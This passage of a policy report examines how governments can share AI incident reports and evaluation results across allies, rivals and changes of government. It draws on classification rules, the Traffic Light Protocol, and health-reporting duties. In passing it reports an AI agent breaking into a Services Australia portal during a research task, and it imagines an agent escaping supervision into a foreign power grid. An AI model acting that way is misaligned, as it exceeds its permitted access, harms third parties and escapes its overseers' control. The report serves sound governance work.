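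Priorities can also change without an election. Donald Trump was president both when "safety" was dropped from the US institute's name in June 2025 and when his task force told developers in October 2026 that they must disclose incidents immediately. Between those dates there was a run of alarming incidents but no presidential election. A review of members timed to elections would have missed both changes.

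The director of national intelligence leads that task force (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), whereas American cooperation on testing started in a standards institute. This may turn out well for the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Kenya is not a member, and its institute has worked with the Americans through a technical network to which both belong. If Washington now receives incident reports as intelligence, Kenya could receive less than before, even if no government decided to exclude it.

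## Choosing what to share with which partner

As the Medicare breach showed, most governments can use a timely warning without knowing the method of attack. Designers can therefore keep more governments in the exchange if they decide what to share item by item instead of sorting governments into friends and outsiders. They will also have shared less that they regret when a friendly government changes. The decision depends on how much harm an item could do in the wrong hands and how long it stays harmful.

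### Three tiers of sensitivity

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the two institutes' information by how much harm a leak could do. Britain and the United States have frontier developers, so their institutes hold information that the Network's other members cannot easily get. She argues that both would gain by sharing some of it. Common standards give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest requirements, openness builds trust, and foreign institutes can take on part of the work. But companies may stop confiding in an institute that shares their secrets, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

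Thurnherr proposes that when an item seems worth sharing, officials ask whether it might contain proprietary or sensitive material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, the item stays out of the Network for now, though it might still be shared bilaterally with a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, officials decide case by case.

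| Tier | Examples | Thurnherr's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases (she calls them "No Brainers") | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software such as the UK's Inspect, definitions of an AI incident | Leaks would do little harm, and other institutes gain capacity and common ground |
| Grey area | Early safety research, detailed test methods, capability forecasts, results for models already on the market | Useful to others, but may show an attacker how to bring out a dangerous ability, or upset the developer |
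| High trust | Reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies, results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other trade secrets | Could help someone steal a model or catch up with its developer |

Incident definitions are in the tier that is easiest to share, which is encouraging because Singapore's proposed pilot would start with them. Incident reports are harder to share. Thurnherr puts companies' cyber incident reports in the top tier because a detailed account of how someone broke into a developer shows others how to do the same, although she thinks a less detailed version could go to the Network. In the Medicare breach, however, a developer's agent got into someone else's system, so a description of what it did there would be of little use to someone trying to steal OpenAI's weights. Once the victims have fixed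 their systems, reports on many of the 2026 incidents could probably be shared more widely than her top tier suggests.

She did the research in 2024 and warns that the framework will need frequent revision, for example if members leave or the two institutes lose their lead in information. Her categories are also broad. "Evaluation results" covers both a model's score on school mathematics and its ability to help with a nerve agent.

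One of her distinctions depends only on the model's release date. Results from testing an unreleased model belong in the high-trust tier until launch and move to the grey area the day after.

### Shelf life

Decisions about sharing should include a separate test of how long the information would stay dangerous if someone disclosed it, because a government that turns hostile in 2029 will still have whatever its predecessor received in 2026. Knowledge of how the agent got into the Services Australia server was dangerous in September 2026, but it is of little use against a server the agency has repaired, though the same method might still work on other sites with the same flaw. Test materials on biological risk can stay dangerous for longer because they can include questions and answers about making weapons, and human biology can't be patched the way software can.

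A small model makes the difference easier to see. It is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates.

Suppose that disclosing an item today would do harm H, in whatever unit one likes. The harm shrinks at a constant rate λ, so that after t years H·e^(−λt) is left, and λ equals ln 2 divided by the half-life in years. The partner turns untrustworthy at a constant yearly rate h, and on the day it turns it discloses everything it holds. The chance that it turns in a short interval dt around time t is h·e^(−ht)·dt. Multiplying that chance by the harm left at the time, and adding up over the whole future, gives

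Expected loss = ∫₀^∞ H·e^(−λt) · h·e^(−ht) dt = H·h/(h+λ)

Suppose h is 0.10, or roughly a one-in-ten chance each year. For a software flaw with a half-life of three months, λ is about 2.77 and the expected loss is about 0.035H. For biological test materials with a half-life of five years, λ is about 0.14 and the expected loss is about 0.42H, twelve times as large a share of the harm. The gap would be wider still because H is likely to be much larger for the biological materials.

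If the partner deletes the item after one year, the sum stops at t = 1, which multiplies the result by 1 − e^(−(h+λ)). The expected loss on the test materials falls from 0.42H to about 0.09H. For the software flaw, it falls only from 0.035H to 0.033H, because most of the danger has passed by then.

This holds only if the partner deletes the information on time. A government that turns hostile in its third year had no particular reason to cheat at the end of its first, so a missed deletion is more likely to come from carelessness, such as a copy left in a backup, an attachment in somebody's mailbox or a page of an analyst's notes. If deletion fails half the time, the expected loss rises back to about 0.25H.

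The assumptions fail in several places:

- Nobody has measured h. There is no public case of a government passing on another's frontier AI findings, so 0.10 may be far too high. With h at 0.02, the two losses without deletion fall to about 0.007H and 0.13H.
- The rate is not constant. Risk bunches around elections, and also around quarrels and new appointments that no calendar predicts. A sender may want to hold back long-lived material in the month before a close election and send it afterwards.
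- A government that turns may keep what it has to itself, in which case the model overstates the loss. On the other hand, a perfectly loyal partner can be hacked, and the sender should add that risk to h.
- Danger does not always fade smoothly. A flaw stays fully dangerous until someone patches it, then drops sharply. Some items get worse with age, such as a record of the steps at which a model failed, which becomes more useful to a criminal once a better model can do them.
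- The model counts only losses. A warning can earn its whole benefit in a day, when the recipient closes a hole, so a large expected loss is not by itself a reason to stay silent.

The ranking is more reliable than the figures because it holds for any value of h. A longer-lived item always has a larger share of its harm at risk, so a designer who has no idea how likely a partner is to turn still knows which items to worry about.

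### Several versions of one evaluation

Officials deciding whether to share an evaluation can usually choose how much detail to include. Canada's industry department, ISED, has published guidance on this, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, as part of a series by members of the Network. The guidance starts from a presumption of openness. At a minimum, it asks evaluators to state what a test was for, how it worked, which model and settings it covered, how uncertain the result is, and any conflict of interest. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developers, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

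Suppose an institute gives a new model 100 tasks on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, and the model completes 83. The institute could write four versions of this result. The shelf lives in the table are rough guesses.

| Version | Contents | Possible recipients | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Which model, what kind of danger, what to do now | Any government whose people use the model | Until the developer repairs the safeguards |
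| Result with its uncertainty | The score and its likely range, the model version and settings, the limits of the test, the evaluator's ties to the developer | Members of the Network | A year or so, until newer models replace this one |
| Method | How the testers built and scored the tasks and drew out the model's full ability, with a few invented examples | Institutes that run such tests themselves | Years, if the techniques also work on later models |
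| Full test set | Every task and answer | Nobody by default | Many years |

The range in the second version is essential because a health minister who compares two models by their scores alone could restrict the wrong one. A model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the score ISED also uses as its example, would score between about 74 and 89 on similar questions, with 95 per cent confidence. A rival model that scores 87 may therefore be no better.

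ISED would withhold test sets that contain dangerous knowledge, as well as harmless ones that would become useless as tests once models had trained on them. For dangerous sets, it suggests that the evaluator describe the contents, perhaps with synthetic examples, and explain how it created and validated the data, so that others can judge the result without seeing the set itself. An ally that wants to test a different model could also ask the institute that owns the set to run the test. The institute would then not have to share the materials, but the ally would depend on it.

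ISED and Thurnherr disagree somewhat about what to share with the Network. ISED lists the Network's government members among the trustworthy parties that could receive, over a secure connection, results showing how to jailbreak a model. Thurnherr puts detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities in a grey area, to be decided case by case. Her caution makes more sense when a technique works on many models, because it is likely to stay useful for longer. ISED's openness makes more sense when the developer is about to block the technique. ISED also treats "trusted actors" as a fixed group, but a change of government can change who belongs in it.

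Shorter versions are harder for the recipient to check. An institute that gets the method can repeat the test and may notice if a result looks too mild. A ministry that gets only two-line warnings has to trust the sender, whether or not a warning arrives. Removing detail therefore protects the sender if the recipient's government changes, but it leaves the recipient more exposed to a change in the sender's government. ISED's minimum list helps, especially the line on conflicts of interest. Governments could add to that line the name of the office that approved the text.

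### What a rival can hear

The United States and China trust each other with very little, so any information they can share is probably safe to share with almost anyone. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, quotes him as wanting more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The proposal left out export controls on AI chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and so avoided the most bitter dispute in this field.

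Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the idea in Washington that same week. Item seven of the Chinese list of results, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), provides for a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November, and for "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published nearly the same wording, with "super intelligence" in place of AI. Neither government explained what would go through the channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

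In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and still spoke of the channel as something they had agreed to establish. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's account of that meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes an understanding that humans should be involved in any major military action, but nothing about the channel. The presidents expect to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments have agreed that a channel should exist, but have published no trigger, form or contact office.

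The most detailed public design, Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, predates the agreement. They wrote it for the think tank IAPS after the presidents' summit in Beijing in May. The paper proposes a voluntary channel for factual, technical information about incidents that threaten both countries: malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by criminals or terrorists, thefts by third parties, and effects that cross a border by accident. The channel would not carry intelligence or accusations, and attacks that one state attributes to the other would be handled elsewhere. An incident would have to endanger life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response, so the Medicare breach would almost certainly not qualify.

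In the shelf-life model, a rival is a partner that has already turned. The expected loss is then all of H, whatever the half-life, so a government should share only information that would do almost no harm in the rival's hands, or that would benefit the sender enough to justify the harm. Suppose an American research agent escapes supervision and gets into the network of a Chinese power company. Washington would want Beijing to know within hours that the agent is out of control, which internet addresses it is using, how to block it, and that the developer is shutting it down. It would withhold how the developer built the agent and what American evaluators know about its other abilities. Whether to share the flaw that let the agent in is a harder decision, because the Chinese company needs to fix it and American companies may run the same software. It may be best to tell the software's maker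 first and Beijing as soon as there is a patch.

Beijing would want such a call because otherwise it has to guess whether the United States is attacking its power grid, and Washington wants it to guess correctly. Karson and Koh see signs that both governments are worried about similar things. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". China has sometimes demanded concessions for taking part in such arrangements, and Karson and Koh think a shared sense of risk is the best protection against this.

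A government told that an incident was an accident may doubt it, because an attacker would say the same thing. On the first day, neither government may know whether it was an accident or an attack. A notice is therefore most useful when it includes facts the recipient can check on its own machines, such as the addresses and commands the agent used.

Older hotlines have a poor record. Karson and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington line went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. The defence ministries' line needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow if an AI agent is spreading. Karson and Koh recommend civilian hosts and frequent routine traffic, so that the people at each end know each other before a crisis. As American hosts, they suggest the State Department and, for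 technical knowledge, the centre now called CAISI, though CAISI may have too few staff for the job.

The governments' actions so far fit only part of this advice. The channel's sponsors are civilian, but the first AI dialogue took place within the talks on tariffs and trade, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This arrangement gives AI regular attention from senior officials, but it also means the next tariff dispute could disrupt the dialogue. A tax dispute has already held up joint AI research between the US and the UK.

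The information shared through such a channel is nevertheless the least vulnerable to changes of government. If relations collapse, each side loses future notices, which is serious, but nothing it has already sent can hurt it. A government can apply the same standard to friendly countries by asking whether it would send an item to a country it no longer trusted. If it would, it can share the item with every member without worrying about who wins their elections.

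### A small club or a broad membership

The case for a small club is partly about speed and discretion. Karson and Koh prefer two parties to many because fewer participants means less to coordinate and fewer competing agendas. The Five Eyes governments already have secure lines and cleared staff. The model adds some arithmetic. If n partners each turn independently at rate h, the first of them turns at rate n·h, and the expected loss from the first disclosure becomes H·nh/(nh+λ). With h at 0.10 as before:

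| Recipients | Half-life of three months | Half-life of five years |
|---|---|---|
| One ally | 0.035H | 0.42H |
| Four (the rest of the Five Eyes) | 0.13H | 0.74H |
| Nine (the rest of the Network) | 0.25H | 0.87H |

Sending a short-lived item, such as a warning, to nine governments risks a smaller share of the harm it could cause than sending a long-lived item, such as a full test set, to one close ally. Even four recipients is a lot for a long-lived item. A warning's short shelf life is therefore a good reason to share it widely, but a close alliance is a weak reason to share a full test set.

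The assumption that partners change course independently is doubtful, because allied governments influence each other, as Britain's renaming of its institute suggests. If all nine partners always changed course together, sharing with them would be no riskier than sharing with one. The actual risk is presumably somewhere between that and the risk if they were independent. But partners that change course together also stop sharing information at the same time. A small club built around the United States would get most of its reports from American companies through Washington, so a single policy change there could leave the other members with few reports.

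Broad membership cannot replace that supply, but it would add evidence that a group limited to developers' home countries lacks, from places where people use the models in other languages and for other purposes. Examples include Kenya's fraud tasks for the joint tests and the user reports that Singapore hopes to collect. With more sources, the exchange would also lose less if any one of them stopped contributing.

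States that use frontier models without building them also have a claim to this information, because they bear part of the risk and have almost no say over how developers manage it. Thurnherr observes that others may see Britain and the United States as having a greater responsibility to prevent harm as models improve, and that openness is one way for the two governments to show they accept that responsibility. The claim is strongest when an AI agent has entered a country's own systems. That country needs the technical details sooner than any ally does, and it should get them even if it belongs to no information-sharing group.

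However, most of these states have few reports to contribute, and some have weak security or governments that might use threat intelligence against their own critics. The politics are also difficult. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the UN to take the central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported in September, while it continues to talk to Washington directly. Incident notices don't restrict research, so Trump's objection need not apply to them, but a White House opposed to global regulation might still refuse to send them to a UN office.

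Governments can avoid much of this choice by sharing different versions of the information with different groups. Warnings and incident definitions could go to every state that wants them. Evaluation results, with their uncertainty, could go to the Network. Methods and details of unpatched flaws would go only to the few governments that can act on them, and full test sets would stay with the institutes that wrote them. A new member could then join without the others having to trust it with much sensitive material.

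Outer members may come to feel that they supply information and get nothing back. A hospital in Nairobi that reports a strange failure and never hears what caused it is unlikely to report another, and its government is likely to decide that the exchange isn't worth the effort. Anyone who submits a report should therefore receive the explanation of that case when there is one, in as much detail as is safe, even if it comes from a tier the sender could not otherwise see.

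## Restricting what recipients may do with the information

After choosing which version of a report each partner receives, a government can also attach conditions to it, as intelligence services have done for decades. They grade reports by how much harm a leak would do, limit the most sensitive parts to named readers, forbid recipients to pass reports on without permission, and write a second version that leaves out how they obtained the information. All of this relies on the recipient keeping its word, and a change of government may put people in charge who did not make the original promise.

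### From a secret source to a usable warning

Suppose an informant tells British intelligence that a criminal group is using a particular frontier model to break into hospital networks. The British want American, Canadian and Kenyan hospitals to defend themselves, but the group may identify the informant if too many details spread.

Governments start by classifying the report. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order on American secrets, has three levels: Top Secret if a leak could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage" and Confidential for "damage". The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) has a fourth, lower level, Restricted, for information whose disclosure could be disadvantageous. In Washington, the British report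 keeps its original marking or gets an American marking that protects it at least as well. American officials can read it only if they have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know.

Both sets of rules let the originator name a date or an event that ends the secrecy. For AI, an event such as the developer blocking the criminals' method is often better. Clearances are a bigger obstacle, since many people who test models or run hospital networks don't have one. The American order lets agencies show less sensitive foreign information to uncleared people who need it, as long as the sending government wouldn't protect it more strictly.

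The informant's identity goes into a compartment, a set of information open only to named people or bodies, whatever clearance others hold. The American version is the "special access program". Normally only a few very senior officials can create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual rules would not protect it. They must keep the number of readers "reasonably small" and review the program every year. A compartment gives some protection against political turnover if it lists people instead of posts, because a new appointee does not inherit a predecessor's access. That protection is lost if the recipient's government can add names without asking the originator.

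Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass information on or put it to a new use without the originator's consent. Intelligence services call it the third-party rule when they share information with each other. The American marking for it is ORCON. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, explains how it works in *Application of Dissemination Controls*. Passing ORCON material beyond its authorised readers "requires advance permission from the originator". Recipients also need permission before they take investigative, operational or legal action based on it, so an agency would have to ask before using the report to seize the criminals' servers.

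Such a rule only works if somebody answers the requests. American originators must review them within three days and should generally decide within seven. They have 24 hours if the matter is urgent, and must justify a refusal in writing. An AI exchange would need similar deadlines, plus a rule for what happens if a change of government has left nobody to answer requests.

The international versions are shorter. NATO's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1997) commits members to use classified information only for the treaty's purposes and not to disclose it outside the alliance "without the consent of the originator". The Council of the European Union requires the originator's written consent before anyone lowers a document's classification or removes its markings. The Council is replacing these rules, but the public version of its *Draft Council Decision on the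 security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025) has the entire text of the draft deleted.

An AI agreement should name the office that receives the information and treat the rest of that government as a third party, except for whoever has to fix the problem. American recipients of ORCON material may share it within their own agency, with their headquarters and with officials who directly support the head of their department. If an AI agreement copied this rule, a finding meant for engineers at a testing institute could reach a minister's political staff without anyone violating the agreement.

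Finally, the British write a version that the hospitals can use. American agencies call this a tearline, which ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* defines as the part of a report that gives the substance "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". It must be consistent with the original and suit the broadest possible readership. In this case it might name the model, describe the attack and list the settings that stop it, but leave out the informant, the group's name and the date of the conversation. A hospital deciding whether to shut down a network also needs to know how credible the source is. When American agencies issue an unassessed threat report with specific targets or methods, the tearline must include this, even if the credibility is "undetermined".

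### Traffic lights for an AI incident

Most AI incident reports will pass between people who have no security clearances. Cybersecurity teams use a simpler system of labels that specify how widely recipients may share information. The standard is the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. It has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022.

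The table applies the labels to the Medicare breach as Australia might have reported it on the day Services Australia confirmed the flaw. The assignment of labels is hypothetical.

| Label | How far the recipient may share | Part of the Medicare report |
|---|---|---|
| RED | No further than the individuals who received it | The exact way in, while the flaw is open, for named engineers at the agency and investigators at OpenAI |
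| AMBER+STRICT | Within the recipient's organisation, to those who need to know | The model, its instructions and the missing safeguards, for Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| AMBER | As above, and to the organisation's clients who need to know | The addresses and commands the agent used, for foreign cybersecurity agencies to pass to the bodies they protect |
| GREEN | Within the recipient's community, but not through public channels | A warning that an agent on a harmless research task broke into a statistics portal, with advice on what to check |
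| CLEAR | Anyone | That the breach happened, and what investigators have found so far about patient data |

The sender should issue the report as separate documents or detachable parts, so that nobody has to withhold a GREEN warning because a RED paragraph is attached. The sender should also relabel the parts as the danger passes. Once the flaw is patched, much of the RED part should become AMBER or GREEN.

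AMBER can be misread in an international exchange because, under FIRST's definitions, an organisation can be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body. A government might take the label as permission to share with every member of the exchange when the sender meant one office. FIRST lets senders add their own restrictions, so the exchange should define "organisation" once for everybody, or senders should write the office's name beside the label.

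The labels are quick to use, but the penalties for ignoring them are weak. CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the protocol is not a formal classification scheme and doesn't cover encryption or handling. A civil servant may go to prison for leaking a classified document, but is unlikely to face more than the sender's annoyance for improperly forwarding an AMBER email.

### What a new government inherits

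A new government inherits its predecessor's files and is bound by its predecessor's promises. NATO's agreement even contains a survival clause, which keeps a state bound by its existing obligations after it leaves. But the new government decides whether to enforce those promises against its own officials. The American duty to protect foreign governments' information rests partly on an executive order, which a president can replace by signing another. A foreign partner can protest or stop sending new material, but neither response recovers the material it has already shared.

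Designers can therefore try to leave less information in the recipient's files. The measures below differ mainly in whether they still work without the new government's help.

Query access works best on this test. The originator keeps the information on its own servers, and partners send questions instead of receiving a copy. European police forces already search each other's DNA databases this way. They first learn whether there is a match, then request the person's details separately. In an AI exchange, a Canadian analyst could submit an internet address from a hospital's logs and learn whether it appears in a British case. If Canada's government turned hostile, Britain could close the connection, and Canada would keep only the questions it had sent and the answers it had received.

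A partner may reconstruct much of a database from those answers by asking enough questions. Sending partners a list of internet addresses in scrambled ("hashed") form would not hide them, because the older type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and one graphics card can hash them all and compare the results with the list in under a minute. The originator therefore has to answer the questions itself, limit their number and watch for attempts to extract the database.

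Query access has two further drawbacks. The originator learns from each question what its partner is worried about, and a government may not want to reveal such worries about its own hospitals. Access also depends on the originator's politics. If the UK government lost interest and switched off the server, Canada would lose the whole archive at once, whereas it would still have a copy stored in Ottawa. Partners should therefore keep copies of warnings and use queries for the details behind them.

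The same idea applies when an institute runs a dangerous test set on an ally's behalf, so that the tasks never enter the ally's files. But the ally has to give the institute access to the model it wants tested, and the developer may object. The ally also has to trust a result it can't repeat. And if the two sides discuss any tasks to explain a failure, the ally's staff will remember them.

Accepting restrictions on use may become the only way for allies to benefit from American cybersecurity tests. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order of June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Assessments may go to developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for sharing them with foreign governments.

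Where partners do need to read the material, the originator can put an end date on their access. The Council of the European Union requires this for its own staff, whose authorisations to see more sensitive documents specify a level and an end date. The White House order likewise plans for developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Expiry prevents a login from passing unnoticed to whoever holds the job next, and it lets the originator delay renewal until it has met the new minister. It takes little work, although somebody has to renew access for every reader. A lapse during an incident could do harm, so the exchange would need an emergency extension that a duty officer can grant. Readers can still keep screenshots and notes after their access expires.

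An access log records who opened what and when. It doesn't stop anybody, though people who know about it tend to be more careful. It is most useful after a partner turns hostile, when the originator has to work out which flaws to patch first and which test sets to retire. The originator should keep the log on its own server, because a new government could alter or lose a log it held itself. American recipients must also document any onward sharing of ORCON material and report figures on it every year, but this depends on their honesty. Logs are of little use unless someone reads them, which takes staff time, and a log of every page an ally's analysts have opened is itself sensitive.

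Individually marked copies help to trace a leak. Under the EU rules, documents at Secret or above that go out in several copies carry a copy number on every page, but a leaker can cut that off. A sender can also vary the wording between copies. Four places with two harmless alternatives each give 2⁴ = 16 versions, enough for the nine other members of the Network. For test sets, a neater method is to give each institute a few tasks that nobody else has. If a company's model later reproduces a task that only one institute received, that institute's copy was probably the source.

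The mark helps only after information has leaked, and it doesn't prove that the partner who held the copy leaked it, because a hacker may have stolen it. A leaker can also paraphrase the text or compare two copies to find the differences. Separate versions take work to maintain, and giving institutes different tasks makes their scores slightly harder to compare, a problem the Network has spent two years trying to reduce. The unique tasks should therefore not count towards the score.

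Agreed deletion depends most on the partner's good faith, so it should happen early, while relations are still good. Under the EU procedure, a registry destroys the document and updates its records, with a cleared witness present for anything marked Secret or above. The registry keeps a signed certificate of destruction for at least five years, or ten for Top Secret. This procedure covers the registered copy, but it does not cover a photograph on somebody's phone or the search index of an AI assistant that took in the document on the day it arrived. An AI agreement should explicitly mention such indexes and any model that an institute has trained on the material.

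Deletion also destroys evidence that might explain a later incident, and national law may forbid it. Even the EU's procedure is subject to archiving rules. Deletion is therefore worthwhile mainly for material that stays relevant for a long time.

None of these measures affects what readers remember. An engineer who has studied a way around a model's safeguards can explain it to a new minister from memory. The only way to limit that risk is to keep the number of readers small from the start.

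### When domestic law overrides the promise

A government's own law can also require it to break a promise of secrecy. *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years*, from Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT), quotes FIRST as saying that the labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws anywhere. An official who receives a request for an AMBER report can't refuse it just because of the label.

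Classification is a better defence, but it has limits. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that American agencies may withhold information under that exemption only if it is "in fact properly classified" under an executive order. The 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or spare an organisation embarrassment. They may classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official taking part. Other exemptions may protect a company's trade secrets, but a report that merely makes an AI developer look careless could well become public.

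The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security, and this category includes information that a foreign government provided expecting it to be kept confidential. Foreign partners should therefore state that expectation on the first page of every sensitive report rather than rely on an understanding between two officials, since one of them may have left by the time the request arrives.

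Statutes can also require an agency to pass information on to other parts of its government, so a partner that shares information with one office may be sharing it with several without realizing it. CISA's guide gives the example of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected certain threat information that reached federal agencies but also required those agencies to share it with one another.

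Courts are less predictable. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told Britain about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The government had argued that publication would break the third-party rule, also called the control principle. The judges took the rule seriously, but an American court had already made similar findings public. Parliament restricted such disclosure orders in 2013. An AI exchange could face the same problem if patients sued over a breach and asked for everything their government knew about the model.

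Legislatures also have a strong claim to see the material, particularly when they are investigating whether ministers ignored a warning. American originator control allows for this, since urgent requests on behalf of congressional oversight committees get an answer within 24 hours. The limits of legislative access are still in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) reports that President Trump objected in 2017 to a requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice of new special access programs. If the messages that Australia's government tabled after the Medicare breach had included a British notice about the same model, officials would have needed a way to consult London before publication.

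An exchange can't exempt its members from these laws by agreement, and trying to would give the next government a good reason to denounce it. Instead, before sharing any information, members could list the laws that might force them to disclose it. They could also promise to tell the originator about a disclosure request in time for it to object or propose redactions. A sender that knows Australian committees publish emails can keep the exploit in a separate file on its own server rather than include it in the email.

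### Need to know and need to share

The most serious objection to all these restrictions is that they stop analysts from connecting facts. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report contains the best-known evidence for this objection.

In June 2001 an FBI analyst met agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the USS Cole. She had National Security Agency reports linking Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the 9/11 hijackers, to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The reports were marked to require the Justice Department's permission before criminal investigators could see them, so she did not share them. The agents would have recognised the facility from an earlier case, and the 9/11 Commission judged that they would have become very interested in Mihdhar. By late August the NSA had cleared its information for the agents, but staff who misunderstood the rules still kept a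 criminal investigator out of the search for Mihdhar.

The Commission concluded that need-to-know rules assume officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Intelligence officers had worried about this much earlier. The CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking* records that the marking had been a matter of "special concern" since it took effect in October 1975.

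This problem applies to AI incidents. The same model might fail oddly once at a bank in Singapore, once on a portal in Canberra and once at a hospital in Nairobi. If each government restricts access to its case, nobody will see that there are three, although the pattern may matter more than any single case.

Sharing everything can lead to leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network where the State Department had made them more widely available after 2001. The Commission was also writing about agencies that answered to the same president, so its argument is weaker between governments, because the receiving analyst may soon work for a minister with very different plans for the material. The argument is still a good reason to share the facts that reveal a pattern, but a much weaker reason to share the sources behind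 them.

The Commission recommended a similar approach. Agencies should separate a report's content from its sources when they first write it, put the most shareable version first, and let readers request more through a network that records their requests. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) connects the tearline directive with the intelligence reform law that Congress passed in 2004, after the Commission's report. With some exceptions, American threat reports under originator control must now include a tearline, so agencies can no longer use a strict marking on the source to justify withholding the warning.

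Sharing the warning widely and the source narrowly is the right default for AI, but it might not have been enough in 2001. The link to the facility would have alerted the New York agents, but it came from intercepted communications, so a cautious editor would probably have cut it from the tearline. In an AI incident, the equivalent might be the exact version of the model, an unusual tool the agent used or an address it connected to. Before settling on a standard warning, the members should ask each other's analysts which details they need to match one case with another, and include those unless there is a specific reason not to. If a detail has to be withheld, analysts can still find a match through a yes-or-no query. The Canadian analyst with an address from a hospital's logs would learn that Britain has a case involving the same address, and whom to call about it, without learning that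 Britain had an informant.

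## Setting duties to report

All these restrictions apply only if a government sends information. Public health officials have worked for decades on getting governments to report, and their main instrument, the International Health Regulations, binds nearly every country. The current version dates from 2005, and its drafters wrote it soon after SARS spread from southern China. The disease appeared there in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003.

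### Four questions and a deadline

The regulations place the duty to report on the country where an event occurs. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza to the WHO, without this assessment. For other events, they use a one-page flow chart, Annex 2, to judge whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

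If the answer to two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The notice goes through the country's focal point, the office that sends and receives reports at all hours. Officials then send laboratory results, case numbers and details of control measures as they learn them. If they know too little to answer the questions, they can consult the WHO in confidence instead of waiting.

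Three of the questions can be answered yes before anyone is harmed. The table adapts them to AI and applies them to the Medicare breach as Australia understood it on 15 September 2026, the day it confirmed the flaw.

| Question in Annex 2 | Version for AI | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Has the event done serious harm? | Probably not, since OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records |
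| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Did the system do something its developer did not expect? | Yes |
| Could it spread internationally? | Could the same model or method cause the same trouble in other countries? | Yes, since many governments run similar portals |
| Could it lead to restrictions? | Are other countries likely to block the model or the service? | Possibly |

Australia would have had to notify by 16 September, although the breach arguably met none of the legal definitions that oblige companies to report. But the test would need regular revision, because if agents keep breaking into websites, the next intrusion will no longer be unexpected and the second question will no longer cover it.

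### When the report comes from someone else

Under Article 9 of the regulations, the WHO may use reports from any source, such as a doctor, a newspaper or another government. Before acting on a report, it must ask the country concerned to verify it. That country has 24 hours to send a first reply or acknowledgement and share whatever information it has. The WHO then offers to help assess the event. If the government declines, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows when the size of the risk justifies this.

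Countries also have to report on each other to some extent. A government that finds an imported case should tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, so that a neighbour's report can reveal an outbreak.

A government's own notification gets more protection. The WHO can use it to assess the event and offer help, but generally may not pass it to other countries until one of several conditions holds:

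- The WHO has declared an international emergency.
- It has confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders.
- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the country lacks the means to carry them out.
- The travel or trade affected calls for international measures at once.

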